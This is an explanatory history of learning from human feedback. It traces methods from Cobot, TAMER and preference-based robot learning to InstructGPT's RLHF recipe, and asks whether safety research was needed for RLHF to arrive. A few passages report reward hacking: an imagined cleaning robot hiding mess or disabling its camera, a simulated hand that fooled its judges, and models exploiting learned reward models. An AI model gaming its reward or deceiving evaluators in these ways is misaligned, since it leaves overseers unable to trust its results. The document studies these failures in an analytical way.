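# Learning from human feedback before 2017, and whether RLHF would have arrived without AI safety research

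## What is learning from human feedback, and what does it mean to ask whether RLHF would have come anyway?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce output that the second model rates highly. Most people who know of RLHF learned of it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. By 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were also using it on their language models, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

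Researchers in robotics and interactive learning had been training machines from human approval and comparisons for years when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got the approach to work at scale with deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most recent progress in AI. Most of the team worked at OpenAI or at DeepMind, a London laboratory, and they connected their result to a worry about AI systems whose objectives differ from what people want. Some of the researchers who then applied the method to language models shared that worry. People in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, still disagree about whether RLHF would have come without them. The answer depends a good deal on what "RLHF", "come" and "without them" mean.

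### An office robot and its reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents in machine learning using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot is the agent, meaning the thing that acts. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as when there is a cup on the floor or its battery is half full. A reward function defines the robot's task by scoring what it does, for instance with one point for every piece of litter in the bin. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run through the office, and a segment is a few seconds of a trajectory. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error, and the training procedure adjusts its policy to increase the total reward.

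Nothing in that procedure checks whether the reward function matches what the office staff want. For some jobs the match is easy. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the same vocabulary with a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, which is most of what people want from a thermostat.

Cleaning is different because a good reward for it is hard to specify. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the designer rewards the robot for an office free of visible mess, it might cover the mess, switch off its own camera, or hide when people come by to report a new spill. If the reward is only for moving a box across the room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can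 list everything a robot might damage. The designer's actual goal is closer to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. That inspection would take too long to repeat for every training run, so the designer uses something easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

Even a small simplification of a reward can lead a robot to make the wrong choice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a house where cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. Suppose the designer gives the robot one point per room instead, and the robot has time to clean either the kitchen or the other two rooms. It will clean the other two because they earn two points and the kitchen earns one, although the owner values them at 2.5 and the kitchen at 3. If the bedroom were worth 2, the same simplification would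 do no harm, because the attic and bedroom together would be worth as much as the kitchen. In this house, a simplified reward goes wrong precisely when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true values, and a designer who cannot state those values cannot check for this.

Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear how to express "clean" or "scrambled" in camera pixels and joint angles, although anyone can tell by looking whether the task was done.

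### What the person has to do

People can communicate a task to a machine without writing a reward function, and the methods differ mainly in how much they require of the person.

With a demonstration, the person does the task and the machine either copies it or infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing. The person must be able to perform the task in a form the machine can use. That requirement is reasonable for wiping a desk with a human-like arm but not, as Christiano and colleagues noted, for controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike ours.

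Evaluative feedback is approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done, given as a number or a button press. For example, an office manager might press "good" when a robot bins a sweet wrapper and "bad" when it bins a phone. She doesn't need to know how to steer the robot, but she does need to judge it by the same standard from day to day. TAMER, a system from the late 2000s, learned from this kind of signal.

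A comparison takes even less effort. The manager watches two clips of the robot at work and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people than scores in some of their tasks, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. But each comparison carries little information. It shows which clip was better, but not by how much or whether either was good, so the trainer needs many of them. When comparisons replace numerical rewards altogether, researchers call the method preference-based reinforcement learning.

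Both kinds of judgement depend on good work being easier to recognise than to do or define, which Casper and colleagues count among RLHF's main advantages. In one failure they describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the people judging it saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which from their angle looked the same as reaching for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious mistakes of hand-written ones, but that agents can still exploit them, even in simple settings.

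### The recipe for language models

A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. That makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Lambert explains that a model with only this training might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web.

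The terms used for the office robot also apply to language models, in a simpler form. The language model is the policy, and a whole answer counts as one action. A trajectory is usually one prompt and one answer, because the answer does not determine which prompt comes next.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of the recipe that became standard. They applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and called the result InstructGPT. The recipe has three steps.

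1. Supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of their own and some that customers had typed into OpenAI's website. GPT-3 then trained further on this material, about 13,000 prompts in all. The training works as before, by predicting the next token, but on examples that people have chosen.
2. The reward model. Contractors saw several answers to the same prompt and ranked them, for about 33,000 prompts. A language model modified to output a single number trained on these rankings until it tended to give the preferred answers higher numbers. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all of them would change nothing. The target was noisy too, since any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.
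3. Reinforcement learning. The model from the first step wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, this time with no people involved. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from its starting point.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. With enough optimization against the reward model, the language model learns to produce text that scores very well but that people dislike. The second and third steps can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

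In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a particular answer one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes it, the model learns from a signal that covers the whole response and also indicates which responses to avoid.

For the largest model, the supervised step and the reinforcement learning together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues presented this as good news for alignment. It also bears on whether RLHF would have come anyway, because computing needs would not have held back a company that already owned a large language model. Such a company would have had more trouble getting skilled staff and a well-run team of contractors.

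Strictly, RLHF means training a reward model and then training a model against it, so a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning has not had RLHF. Everyday usage is looser, and Lambert says the term now covers several overlapping techniques. He also treats RLHF in the strict sense as one part of a longer process, which by 2026 includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

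### The alignment framing, and who counts as safety-motivated

Nothing in the recipe refers to dangerous AI, and an engineer could describe all three steps as a way to give customers better text. In the alignment framing, learning from human judgement is a way to make powerful AI do what people want.

Ouyang and colleagues, whose paper came from OpenAI's alignment team, used both. They wanted the model to act "in accordance with the user's intention", and they called RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning AI systems more capable than humans. They also reported that, for their customers' uses, alignment work was a better investment than a larger model. In a footnote, they concede that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before release, but they distinguish this from alignment research because the companies' purpose is good performance on one specific use. So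 companies were already using human data alongside the safety work, but the footnote does not show that they were training reward models or would have started to.

Here, "safety-motivated" describes work that people say they did mainly out of concern about the dangers of advanced AI. Many cases are mixed. The 2017 paper gives two reasons for its research on the opening page: learning goals from people would widen what reinforcement learning can do, and it would help with the mismatch between human values and machine objectives. John Schulman co-wrote both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the InstructGPT paper, and he was also the lead author of PPO, a general-purpose algorithm. For someone like him, the label matters less than whether he would have done the same work without the safety concern. If so, his work would still have happened in a history without safety research. Researchers'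 stated reasons are also imperfect evidence, since they choose them with an audience in mind.

### Four stages, and "never" against "later"

"RLHF" in the historical question stands for at least four achievements, which came at different times and partly from different people.

- The basic idea: a machine learns a task from people's judgements instead of a hand-written reward. Christiano and colleagues said plainly that others had considered the approach before them, and cited work going back to 2009.
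- A version with deep neural networks, able to cope with video games and complicated simulated bodies. Their own 2017 paper is the landmark here.
- A version for language models, which Lambert traces to a 2019 paper with many similarities to today's practice.
- A general product, meaning a model that ordinary customers can ask for almost anything. InstructGPT and then ChatGPT reached this stage in 2022.

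An answer for one stage does not settle the others. TAMER shows that the basic idea did not depend on the 2017 paper, but not whether anyone would have applied it to chatbots. The stages also could have come in a different order. Ouyang and colleagues cite work from 2016 onwards that used human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue, so a team might have applied the method to language models without ever training an agent on video games.

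For each stage, "it would never have happened" and "it would have happened later" are different claims. "Never" means that nobody else, in any company or university, would have built the thing. Showing that somebody would have built it eventually refutes that claim, but is almost no help in estimating the delay, which could be a month or ten years. If rivals would otherwise have produced the first chatbot trained with RLHF in 2030, the people who did it in 2022 brought it forward by eight years.

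Delays at different stages do not simply add up. If the deep-learning version had appeared in 2019 instead of 2017, a general product might have been delayed by less than two years, because it also needed a strong language model to start from, and GPT-3 dates from 2020. But OpenAI's researchers spent part of the time between 2017 and 2020 on language-model experiments, published in 2019 and 2020, which the InstructGPT team then followed closely, so there may not have been much spare time to absorb a delay.

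The answer also depends on what we imagine removing. Without the 2017 paper, someone who knew of the idea might have published something similar within a year or two. Without any safety-motivated researchers, OpenAI's alignment team would be gone, including the group that built InstructGPT. If only the safety motive were missing, the same people would presumably still be working on AI, perhaps on making chatbots pleasant to use. An estimate of how long RLHF would have been delayed means little until its author picks one of these scenarios.

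Even without RLHF, there are other ways to make language models more useful. Users can put a few worked examples in the prompt. Companies can stop after supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tune on large public collections of language tasks. Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, so the apparent value of RLHF depends on the alternative it is compared with. The most tempting substitute is direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components. But DPO might not have been available without RLHF, since its inventors were simplifying a problem that earlier work on RLHF had already set up.

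## How did researchers train agents from approval and disapproval?

Some dog trainers pair the sound of a small clicker with food until the click works as a reward on its own, which lets them mark a good movement the moment it happens. In 2002, two research groups tried this technique on artificial dogs. Frédéric Kaplan's group used a robot, and Bruce Blumberg's used a simulated dog that learned sequences of actions and connected them with verbal cues. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found Blumberg's system especially interesting, but noted that neither group had measured performance against an explicit standard. They also thought it unclear whether the methods would work on anything more complex than tricks.

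A click can only signal approval, but other researchers let people signal disapproval as well, and learned a good deal about how people use both options.

### A chat-room regular and a kitchen robot

LambdaMOO, founded in 1990, was a text-only virtual mansion where users moved between rooms, chatted, and typed commands such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on each other. Around 2000, a program from AT&T Labs called Cobot was regularly present in its Living Room, where it appeared to others as an ordinary user. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it became popular. At first it did very little, and about 3 in every 1,000 events in the room involved someone interacting with it. After its makers let it answer questions about who talked to whom and how often, the figure rose to more than 50 in every 1,000.

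In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let their agent, Cobot, begin acting on its own initiative. They explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000) that nobody could write rules for when a remark would amuse a room full of people whose tastes kept changing, so they wanted Cobot to learn from the users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, reading out a line from the Boston Globe, starting a word game, commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two users to each other, or saying nothing. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. A hug also counted as a reward and a spank as a punishment, though with less weight. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that a few keen trainers could not dominate its behavior.

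After five months Cobot had taken 63,123 actions of this kind and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most people lost interest quickly, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback twenty times or fewer. For most users, Cobot's policy stayed close to random choice, but it learned the preferences of the few who persisted. One user gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total, and liked the word game so much that Cobot's policy for that user chose it 99% of the time. Another gave feedback only 69 times and raised Cobot's rate of social commentary to 38%, compared with 11% under random choice.

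Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues gave two explanations: people get bored, so an action they once enjoyed might later irritate them, and users stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. Both of the dedicated trainers gave less feedback as Cobot got better at pleasing them.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) ran a more controlled study at the MIT Media Laboratory, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. They could teach Sophie only by dragging the mouse to send a green or red message, which the program turned into a number between −1 and +1. They could also attach the message to a particular object. All but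 one succeeded, but the people training Sophie did not use the signal as the algorithm assumed.

- Many people tried to give directions. When Sophie stood facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 sent rewards to the empty bowl or tray that she had not touched yet. That could not be praise for anything she had done, so they must have meant "use this next". The instructions had said clearly that the messages were feedback.
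- They praised more than they criticised. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people leaned that way in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing the right things. Some participants believed that she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped criticising because she showed no immediate reaction to it.
- They gave more feedback as time went on. The average was 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, apparently because people came to see that their feedback was helping.

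The last finding seems to contradict Cobot's. The most likely explanation for both is that people put in more effort while they can see the learner improving, and stop when it is good enough or when they lose interest. A designer therefore cannot assume that a lack of feedback is a neutral judgment.

The MIT group changed its system to suit its users. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave trainers a way to guide the robot's next action, and a second study showed significant improvements on several measures of learning. When the group later added a separate button for encouragement, people gave less encouragement through the feedback channel.

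Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward following each action, with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm treated a person's message like any other reward, which can go badly wrong because people tend to give praise. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for every step that looks promising and +1 for the finished cake, after which the session ends. In Sophie's settings each step's reward counted three quarters as much as the one before, so taking promising steps for ever would be worth 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.28 and so on, which adds up to 2. Finishing the cake is worth 1, so the agent does best by never finishing. A real trainer would lose patience long before that, but the calculation shows that praise for progress is different from a reward to be added up over time.

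### TAMER, step by step

Peter Stone, a member of the Cobot team, later moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where he and Brad Knox developed a method that does not add up rewards. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) first described it. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, where "reinforcement" means evaluative feedback from a person.

The agent has a model that predicts what feedback the trainer would give for any action in any situation, and it has no reward function.

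1. It reads any feedback the trainer has given since the last step. If there is none, it goes straight to the third step.
2. It compares the feedback with what the model predicted for the agent's latest behaviour, and adjusts the model to make the difference smaller.
3. It uses the model to predict the feedback for every action now available.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

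The experiments used a linear model to predict the trainer's feedback. A few numbers, called features, describe each action, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an action has features 1 and 2 and both weights are 0, the model predicts 0. If the trainer then presses "good", which counts as +1, the error is 1. Each weight changes by the step size times the error times its feature, so with a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.1 and 0.2.

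The model now predicts 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 for the same action. A second "good" would raise that to 0.75, since each one moves the prediction half of the remaining way to +1. The update also changes the predictions for actions that nobody has judged. An action with features 0 and 3 now scores 0.6, so the agent would choose it over the one the trainer just praised. TAMER can learn from a few button presses because each one also changes its predictions for similar actions. For the same reason, it can go wrong when two actions have similar features but the trainer would consider them different.

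Under step 1, the agent learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. Knox and Stone took this precaution, which was sensible after Cobot, because a silent trainer may be looking away, or may be satisfied and have finished training.

The agent does not look ahead because Knox and Stone assumed that the human trainer has already done so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has to look ahead. A program learning chess, for example, may receive a reward only at the end of the game, and the algorithm has to work out which of forty moves deserve the credit. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a trainer who disapproves of a move in checkers that loses no pieces now but will end badly. If the agent then added up all the disapproval it expected later, it would be doing extra computation to repeat the trainer's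 judgement. So learning from feedback becomes supervised learning, where a model learns to match labels, and the trainer provides the labels.

The agent will behave as the trainer wants even if the model's numbers are wrong, as long as the model ranks the available actions in each situation as the trainer would.

This approach depends on trainers who can see the behaviour soon after it happens and know its long-term effects. Knox and Stone listed tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results as a problem for future work. Exploration also depends on the trainer. Agents usually need to try actions at random to discover good ones, but a TAMER agent can always take the action it predicts the trainer will rate highest, because a trainer who dislikes that action will press "bad" until the agent switches to another. However, if the trainer has never thought of the best action, the agent may never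 find it.

Knox and Stone also expected trainers to change their standards. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall will at first reward it for walking towards the wall, and later only for touching the circle. Their model therefore had to learn continuously and put more weight on recent feedback. They suggested a linear model or a multi-layer neural network, but Deep TAMER, which used a deep network, appeared only after the 2017 paper on human preferences.

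### Which action did the trainer mean?

In Tetris, the agent places a piece less than once a second, so a person can judge each placement separately. In faster tasks, the agent has taken several more actions by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER then divides credit for the feedback among recent time steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one.

To do this, it needs an assumption about how long people take to react. Knox and Stone drew on psychological experiments on response times and ruled out any delay shorter than 0.2 seconds. For their faster task, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Suppose that each time step lasts 0.15 seconds and the key press comes at the end of a step.

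| Time step, counting back from the key press | Part that falls between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1, and the most recent action gets none because the trainer cannot have reacted to it yet. The program multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results, and updates the model as if the sum were the features of a single action. A feature with the value 1 in the two oldest steps and 0 in the others would enter the update as 0.75. With weights of 0 and a step size of 0.1, one "good" would raise that feature's weight by 0.075.

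This handles reactions to past actions, but the kitchen study had shown that people also react to what they expect the agent to do. Knox and colleagues compared this to an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner wants to stop the dog from eating it, but TAMER would treat the shout as disapproval of the staring. The researchers left open how an agent could divide credit between what it had done and what it seemed about to do.

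### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with human trainers who had not been told how it worked. The trainers had one key for approval and another for disapproval. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. Each did two practice runs, and the third run counted. The score is the number of complete rows cleared before the blocks reach the top. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned from the score alone.

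| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two are policy-search methods, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that score well. They learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but eventually performed thousands of times better than TAMER.

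TAMER learned quickly partly because its 22 features, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes, were ones that earlier researchers had found useful in Tetris. But some methods that scored higher used the same kind of model, so this does not explain TAMER's low final score. Knox and Stone suspected their simple way of updating the weights. They also suggested that a linear model might be able to represent an excellent policy but not a person's feedback. Most trainers had also stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better, and it could not improve without feedback.

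In Mountain Car, a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so this task tested the credit rule. Nineteen people each trained three agents for twenty attempts, using the first agent for practice. For comparison, Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from the time the car took. They tuned one version to do well over the first three attempts and another over the first twenty.

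On average, the human-trained agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second version for about the first five attempts, then matched it. The agents of the five best trainers consistently beat both versions, while those of the five worst ended up somewhat behind the second. The four trainers with no background in computer science did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. If anything, the comparison favored the algorithm, because each version had already been through at least fifty rounds of tuning that its learning curve leaves out.

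Human approval helped agents learn quickly at first by sparing them the long early period in which an algorithm tries things a person can see are hopeless. It did not produce excellent play, because an agent could learn only what its trainer could recognise and bothered to signal. There is little reason to ask a person when a computer can keep score and play thousands of games quickly, as in Tetris. Approval is useful when the agent can make only a limited number of attempts, or when nobody can write a rule for scoring the result. Answering customers' questions well is an example of the second case, though none of these researchers was working on it.

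### Adding approval to an ordinary reward

If approval is good at the start and a score is good in the long run, it makes sense to use both. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described human feedback as flawed but rich in information. They considered ordinary reward flawless because it defines the task, though it carries little information. They took two models of human feedback from the Mountain Car experiment, one typical and one the best of the nineteen, and tested eight ways of combining each with SARSA(λ) over 500 attempts.

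The method that did best overall added the predicted human feedback to the agent's estimate for each option when it chose an action, without changing the estimates the algorithm had learned. The feedback was multiplied by a weight that shrank by 2% after every attempt, so only 13% of the original weight was left after 100 attempts. Two other methods also did well. In one, the model of human feedback chose the action some of the time, and less often as training went on. The other, which is the closest of the eight to modern RLHF, gave the agent the predicted feedback as an extra reward, also with a shrinking weight.

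The worst methods changed the structure of the algorithm, for example by adding the prediction as another feature. Knox and Stone noticed that the successful methods guided the agent gently at first and then stopped.

Starting values also caused a problem. SARSA(λ) on its own worked best when it began with high estimates for every action. Whatever the agent tries then turns out worse than expected, so the estimate for that action falls and the agent explores untried ones. But if a model of human feedback steers the agent towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fall first, which counteracts the steering. Low starting values mostly removed this problem. Most of the combinations that beat the plain algorithm after 500 attempts still beat it when it had 1,000.

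These results come from one simple task, and Knox and Stone reported each method with the best setting they had found for it, so the gains are probably overstated. The method that had the least effect used the human model only to judge how good a situation was, without regard to the action. In an earlier experiment, Knox and colleagues had modelled feedback as a judgment of situations alone, and the agent learned almost nothing. People seem to be telling the agent which action to take in a situation, and very little about whether the situation itself is good.

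### Is approval a reward, a label or a correction?

Other researchers used a person's signal directly as reward. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated artificial arm, which took its input from the electrical activity of a person's muscles. They used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and a person occasionally supplied the reward as a single number. The appeal was that patients and clinical staff could teach the arm new movements suited to a particular amputee without a technical description of the task.

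Policy shaping, a 2013 method from a group that included Isbell and Thomaz, instead treated each button press as evidence about whether an action was the right one. It requires an assumed probability that a trainer's press is correct. If this is 0.8 and an action has received two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is correct is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. The method multiplies these probabilities by those from an ordinary reinforcement learner. A trainer whose presses are correct only half the time has no effect. Policy shaping does not need to set how many points a person's approval is worth, whereas Knox and Stone had to try several weights for most of their methods.

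TAMER and policy shaping both assume that an action in a given situation deserves the same feedback whichever agent performs it. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, instead assumes that feedback also depends on the agent's current policy, because people judge an action by whether it is better or worse than what the agent usually does. In the COACH experiment with human trainers, people who had watched the learner improve gave more positive feedback to the same behaviour than people who had watched it decline.

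This is the same problem as in the example of the dog and the wall, and it affects TAMER in particular. Suppose the trainer praises the dog for approaching the wall until the model predicts feedback of nearly +1, then raises the standard and stops praising it. Because TAMER ignores silence, the prediction stays near +1. Touching the wall will also earn +1, so the agent has no strong reason to prefer it until the trainer begins to punish merely approaching. COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes the latest action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged, so the agent keeps a habit even if the trainer stops praising it.

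The same design also gives COACH a weakness. COACH does not build a model of what the trainer wants, so the agent has no source of feedback once the trainer leaves, and a designer has nothing to train a second agent against later. RLHF needs such a model, which makes it closer to TAMER in this respect, although RLHF uses its model as a reward and TAMER does not. Other researchers were exploring comparisons in the same years. These avoid the moving standard more simply, because the trainer only has to judge which of two behaviours is better.

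### Motives and money

These researchers explained why they wanted machines to learn from approval. Knox and Stone wrote that an autonomous car should not learn to drive by crashing into barriers, and that people without programming skills should be able to teach agents what they want. Elsewhere they mentioned that learning by trial and error can cause wear on robots and lose money in trading. Thomaz and colleagues were thinking of robotic assistants for homes, schools, hospitals and offices. Isbell and colleagues wanted a program whose company people would enjoy.

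One of the motives comes close to the alignment framing. In a 2008 paper about Tetris, Knox and Stone observed that some reward functions are hard to define, for example when a driver has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast at the same time. They added that for agents that serve people, the correct behaviour can depend on the particular person's preferences. This is the same problem as that of the office-cleaning robot, which came eight years later. But Knox and Stone presented it as an inconvenience for designers. The dangers they mention are crashes, injuries and lost money, the ordinary hazards of deploying a machine that is still learning.

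The money also came from ordinary sources. The US National Science Foundation funded TAMER, as did DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, through its Bootstrap Learning programme. By 2010 the laboratory also had grants from the Office of Naval Research and the Federal Highway Administration. AT&T employed the Cobot team, and Isbell and colleagues won the best paper award at the Agents-2001 conference for an early report on Cobot.

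Researchers therefore had the basic idea of RLHF by 2000 and a learned model of human judgement by 2008. This history gives less reason to expect that the later stages would have followed. For nine years after the first TAMER paper, most of the work used simple games and small robots, with a trainer who had to watch the agent live. These researchers had good reasons to want an agent that one person could teach in an afternoon, but no obvious reason to pay a team of contractors to judge the output of a very large model.

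### Approval in robotics today

Recent robotics systems still learn from people, but people give feedback in different ways. In a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2025, people first sort examples into successes and failures, and a model trained on those examples provides the reward. While the robot practises, a person watches and takes over the controls when it gets into difficulty. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, described a related approach late in 2025. People mark whole attempts as successful or not and step in with corrections, and a second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing. The robot then learns to favour actions that brought it closer than expected. The COACH team thought people's button presses expressed much the same quantity, but here a model estimates it from one verdict per attempt, so people don't have to press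 buttons throughout.

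## How did researchers train agents from comparisons?

A robot swarm is a large group of small, cheap robots that do a job together, even though any one of them may fail. Swarms are hard to train because engineers know what the group should achieve but not how each robot should behave, so they can't write a reward function for one robot. They can't demonstrate the behaviour either, partly because a person can hardly take the place of a swarm robot. Engineers train many other robots in a simulator, but the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences mean that the real robots don't match the simulated ones.

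A person can watch two attempts at a task and say which came closer to the goal. In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who worked at a computer science laboratory near Paris, built a complete training method on that ability in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They wanted to train a robot with a few dozen to a couple of hundred judgements from one person.

### Preference-based policy learning, step by step

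The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 weights that turned readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. Training repeated four steps.

1. The robot acts out a policy for a fixed number of time steps while the person watches.
2. The person ranks this policy against the ones the robot has already shown.
3. A program fits a score to all the rankings so far, so that policies the person ranked higher also score higher.
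4. The robot tries out variations of its policy with nobody watching. It keeps the one that does best on a criterion based on the score, and shows that one to the person next.

The robot needs two policies to start. Most random policies are too uninteresting to rank, so the program picks one that puts the robot in many different situations and a second that differs from the first as much as possible.

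The third step needs a description of what the robot did. Akrour and colleagues based it on the robot's log of sensor and motor readings rather than on the network's weights, because a tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. A program groups similar readings into states and adds a new state whenever a reading differs from every known one by more than a set amount, so nobody has to tell the robot what a wall or a target is. The description of a behaviour is the fraction of time the robot spent in each state.

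To score a behaviour, the program multiplies each fraction by a weight and adds up the results. Every ranking puts a constraint on the weights. If the person prefers behaviour μᵢ to behaviour μⱼ, the weights w have to satisfy

w·μᵢ − w·μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

The preferred behaviour should score at least one point more than the other, and ξ is the amount by which it may fall short. The program chooses the weights that minimise ½‖w‖² + C·Σξ. The first term favours small weights, and C sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. The technique came from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that puts items such as search results in order.

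Suppose there are only two states. In the first behaviour, the robot spends 70% of its time in state 1 and 30% in state 2, written (0.7, 0.3). The second behaviour is (0.2, 0.8), and the person prefers it. If the program allows no shortfall, the constraint is −0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least 2 more than w₁. The smallest such weights are (−1, 1). The two behaviours then score −0.4 and 0.6, one point apart. A new behaviour, (0.1, 0.9), scores −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, which is higher than both behaviours the person has seen, so the robot has a reason to try it.

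The weights in this example amount to a reward function. Scoring the fractions is equivalent to giving the robot a reward of −1 for every moment in state 1 and +1 for every moment in state 2, then averaging. The researchers called this a "policy return estimate", but it is close to what people now call a reward model.

The score has a blind spot, though. States that the robot has never visited in front of the person have a weight of 0. Imagine a behaviour that spends 10% of its time in state 1, 60% in state 2 and 30% in a new state 3. It scores −0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 of the best behaviour so far. A robot that followed the score alone would have no reason to visit state 3, even if state 3 were the goal. The search criterion in step 4 therefore has two parts:

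criterion = estimated return + α × diversity.

Diversity measures how much the new behaviour differs from the most similar one in the archive. The program counts the states that only the new behaviour visits (a), the states that only the old one visits (b), and the states that both visit (c), and calculates (a + b − c) / (√(a+c) × √(b+c)). Two behaviours that visit the same states get −1. The behaviour that includes state 3 has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2, which gives −0.41. When α is 1, its total is 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09, and the total for (0.1, 0.9) is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the robot explores state 3. When α is 0.25, the totals are 0.40 and 0.55, so the robot chooses (0.1, 0.9) instead. The program raises α when a policy improves on the previous one and lowers it by a smaller step when it doesn't.

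A state's weight can also fall again. It may be high early in training, when reaching the state is an achievement, and drop later, when the person has seen something better. The method can therefore handle a trainer whose standards rise, which was a problem for TAMER.

### A maze and a pair of robots

Akrour and colleagues designed the method to work without a simulator, but they tested it in one so that others could reproduce the results. They also used a rule instead of a person to make the comparisons.

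In the first robot experiment, the robot had to cross a maze. The rule preferred whichever policy came closer to the target, or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was small. The infrared sensors had a range of 6 centimetres, so the robot could not tell apart places away from the walls. Over 41 runs, the robot reached the target after showing an average of 39 policies.

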